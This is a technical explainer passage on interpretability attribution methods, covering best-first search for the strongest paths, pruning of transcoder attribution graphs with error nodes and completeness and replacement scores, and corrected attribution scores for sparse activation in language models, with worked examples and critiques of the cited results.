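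The neuron that was active on images of a 3 but hardly affected the score for 3 is an extreme case. A cut that ranks neurons by net contribution would drop it, along with all 16,384 of its paths. Yet on those images its supporting and opposing paths were about as strong as in cases where its net effect was large. Both totals changed little when Liu and colleagues replaced the black baseline with grey, white or the average image, so the choice of baseline wasn't responsible for their strength. They also switched all the supporting paths to their baseline values at once, then all the opposing ones. Each time, the change in output closely matched the sum of those paths' contributions. This is good evidence that both sets of paths have real effects.

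### Finding the strongest paths

Listing every path quickly becomes impossible, since a similar network with twelve hidden layers has about 1.5 × 10²⁸ of them. Liu and colleagues therefore use a best-first search, which finds the k paths with the largest absolute contributions without examining them all. It builds paths from the input one neuron at a time, always extending the partial path that could still lead to the largest contribution.

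To do this, the search needs an upper limit for every partial path. It first works backwards from the output to find the largest product, ignoring sign, of any route from each neuron at each step of the integral. It then multiplies this by the partial path's own product at each step and adds up the results.

Suppose that there are two inputs, A and B, with two paths each, and that the integral has two steps:

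| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| A2 | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| B1 | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| B2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

1. The limit for A is 4 + 3 = 7 and the limit for B is 3 + 2 = 5, so the search extends A first.
2. It finds that A1 and A2 have sizes of 1 and 4. Both are below B's limit of 5, so it extends B.
3. It finds B1, with a size of 5. No other path can exceed this, so B1 is the strongest.

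If B's limit had been 3, the search would have returned A2 without looking at B's paths. The limit for A is too high because it ignores the opposite signs within A1. Loose limits like this make the search do extra work, and it isn't guaranteed to be fast. In one test, it found the 100,000 strongest paths of the twelve-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop, though memory use peaked at 80 GB.

A simpler method is to pick the top edges or neurons in each layer in turn and list the paths they form. Liu and colleagues found that, to include all the strongest paths, this method had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested when picking edges, and about 10,000 times as many when picking neurons.

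Cancellation probably explains part of this. If one neuron has paths of +5 and −5 and another has ten paths of +0.5, their net contributions are 0 and 5. Ranking neurons by net contribution puts the second neuron ahead, although the first has the two strongest paths. To include the first neuron, we have to keep more neurons in that layer, and each extra neuron adds paths through all the neurons kept in the other layers. Keeping 10 neurons in each of three layers gives 1,000 combinations, and keeping 20 gives 8,000. Edges work better than neurons because an edge fixes two neurons on the path, so its score sums over fewer paths.

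We don't know whether these ratios hold in language models. Storing the derivatives between single neurons in just two layers of GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. Even in the image transformer, Liu and colleagues traced paths through whole attention heads rather than single neurons.

### Pruning an attribution graph

Researchers who trace computations in language models usually score nodes and edges instead of listing paths. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) did this for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It replaced the MLP layers with transcoder features and, as RelP does, held the attention patterns and normalising factors fixed. An edge from one feature to another is then the first feature's activation times the weight between them, and the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation.

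Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph by influence, the measure that *DifFRACT* also uses, which turns the edges into each node into shares of their total absolute value. If there are several possible next tokens, they weight the influence on each token by its probability. They then prune in two steps:

1. Keep the most influential nodes, up to about 80 per cent of the total influence.
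2. Recalculate the influence in the smaller graph. Score each edge as its share times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the top edges until they account for about 98 per cent of the total.

This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable.

The number of inputs the rule keeps varies from node to node. An edge that supplies 5 per cent of the input to a node with an influence of 0.5 scores 0.025, while an edge that supplies 50 per cent of the input to a node with an influence of 0.02 scores only 0.01. This favours the edges that matter most to the output, but the kept edges may explain a particular node poorly.

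Converting edges to shares discards their signs. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. In the ten-input neuron, that would raise the share of the +5.0 from 33 to 53 per cent and lower the share of the −4.0, the second-largest contribution, from 26 per cent to zero. With absolute values, a node that supports the output along one path and opposes it equally along another ranks highly even though its net effect is zero. This mistake is safer because the reader can still see both paths and their original signs.

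The team ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, which supports using influence to decide what to keep. But the comparison ignored signs, so it didn't test whether the graph correctly shows which features support or oppose each other.

### Error nodes and the two scores

Transcoder features only approximate the layers they replace. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had an average normalised error of about 11.5 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues ran this model on the features alone, which let errors build up from layer to layer, it predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts.

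To explain a single prompt, they therefore add whatever the features miss back into the graph as error nodes. An error node feeds later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so tracing stops there. This restores conservation, just as listing the remainder on its own line does for a top-K list.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output. Since each node's incoming shares add up to 1, any influence that doesn't come from the tokens must come from error nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the most important nodes the graph accounts for, so it gives partial credit. It differs from both conservation and circuit completeness.

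The two scores can differ widely because shares multiply along a path. Suppose the output is ten steps from the tokens, and every node gets 90 per cent of its input from earlier features or tokens and 10 per cent from an error node. The completeness score is 90 per cent, but the replacement score is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, as in the chain of all-positive sums.

Shorter paths should therefore help, and Ameisen and colleagues' results fit this. They compared per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer's output, with cross-layer ones, whose features can write to every later layer. On one example prompt, the per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.78 and 0.80) but different replacement scores (0.37 and 0.61). On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer features and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. Raising each completeness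 score to the power of the path length gives 0.40 and 0.60, close to the replacement scores. This is only a rough check, because the scores and path lengths come from different prompts.

Pruning lowers the scores further, because dropped nodes then count as errors. The table shows the results for one prompt about an acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
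| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Sometimes the errors hide the part a researcher most wants to explain. When someone used garbled text to ask the model for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused.

A graph can score highly without showing the model's real mechanism, because its features may reach the right values in a different way. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the original model and to the version with features and error nodes, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Over more layers, the differences grew considerably. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects a few layers away than for long chains.

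### Scores that change when neurons are switched off

So far, every score has come from the full network. Removing low-scoring neurons can change the scores of the others. Suppose a later neuron adds up two inputs of 2 but can't output more than 3. A small change to either input has no effect, so activation times gradient gives both a score of 0. If we remove one, the sum falls to 2, and the other input's score rises from 0 to 2. Removing both because of their original scores would lower the output from 3 to 0.

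Song, Yin and colleagues studied this problem in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (MLSys 2026). They wanted to reduce the computation language models need by switching off a different set of neurons for each input. Switching off a neuron changes the gradients of other neurons in its layer, and both the activations and the gradients in later layers. When they switched off neurons in earlier layers of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the attribution scores in later layers changed much more for MLP neurons than for attention heads.

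Recalculating all later scores after each layer's cut would solve much of the problem, but it takes many extra passes through the model. Song and colleagues instead calculate the scores once and add a correction:

corrected score = xᵢgᵢ + ½|xᵢ| √(Σ gₖ²)

Here xᵢ is the neuron's output, gᵢ is its gradient, and the sum covers all neurons in the same layer. Without the ½, the correction is their upper limit on the error that switching off neuron i causes in a later layer's ranking. They chose ½ because the errors they measured in Phi-2 averaged a little under half of this limit.

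The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The scores are BLEU scores, which measure how closely the wording of the model's answer matches a reference answer. The full model scored 26.52.

| Neurons left on | Ranked by size of output | Ranked by output × gradient | Ranked by corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.95 | 20.73 | 29.30 |
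| 60% | 15.80 | 5.00 | 26.08 |
| 40% | 11.97 | 3.59 | 21.66 |

The correction helped a lot, but the model still lost accuracy. Song and colleagues describe the loss at 40 per cent as within 5 per cent, but the score fell from 26.52 to 21.66, which is about 5 points, or 18 per cent of the full score. The loss was larger in translation, where Qwen2.5-7B's BLEU score fell from 48.68 to 28.15 with 80 per cent of neurons left on, even with the correction.

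The theory behind the correction is also weaker than these results suggest. The proof covers only the effects on later layers. It assumes that switching off a neuron doesn't change the gradients of other neurons in its layer. Song and colleagues describe this effect as minimal. The proof also assumes that the sum of outputs times gradients is the same in every layer, which is true of ReLU networks without biases but not of the models tested, which use smoother activation functions.

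It isn't clear why the correction works so well, either. The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction adds a fixed multiple of each neuron's output size. Phi-2 has 10,240 MLP neurons in each layer, which makes the correction about 50 times as large as the original score for a neuron with a typical gradient. The corrected ranking should therefore be close to a ranking by output size alone, yet it performed much better than that ranking. Someone explaining a single prompt doesn't need the correction, because they can usually recalculate the scores after each cut instead.
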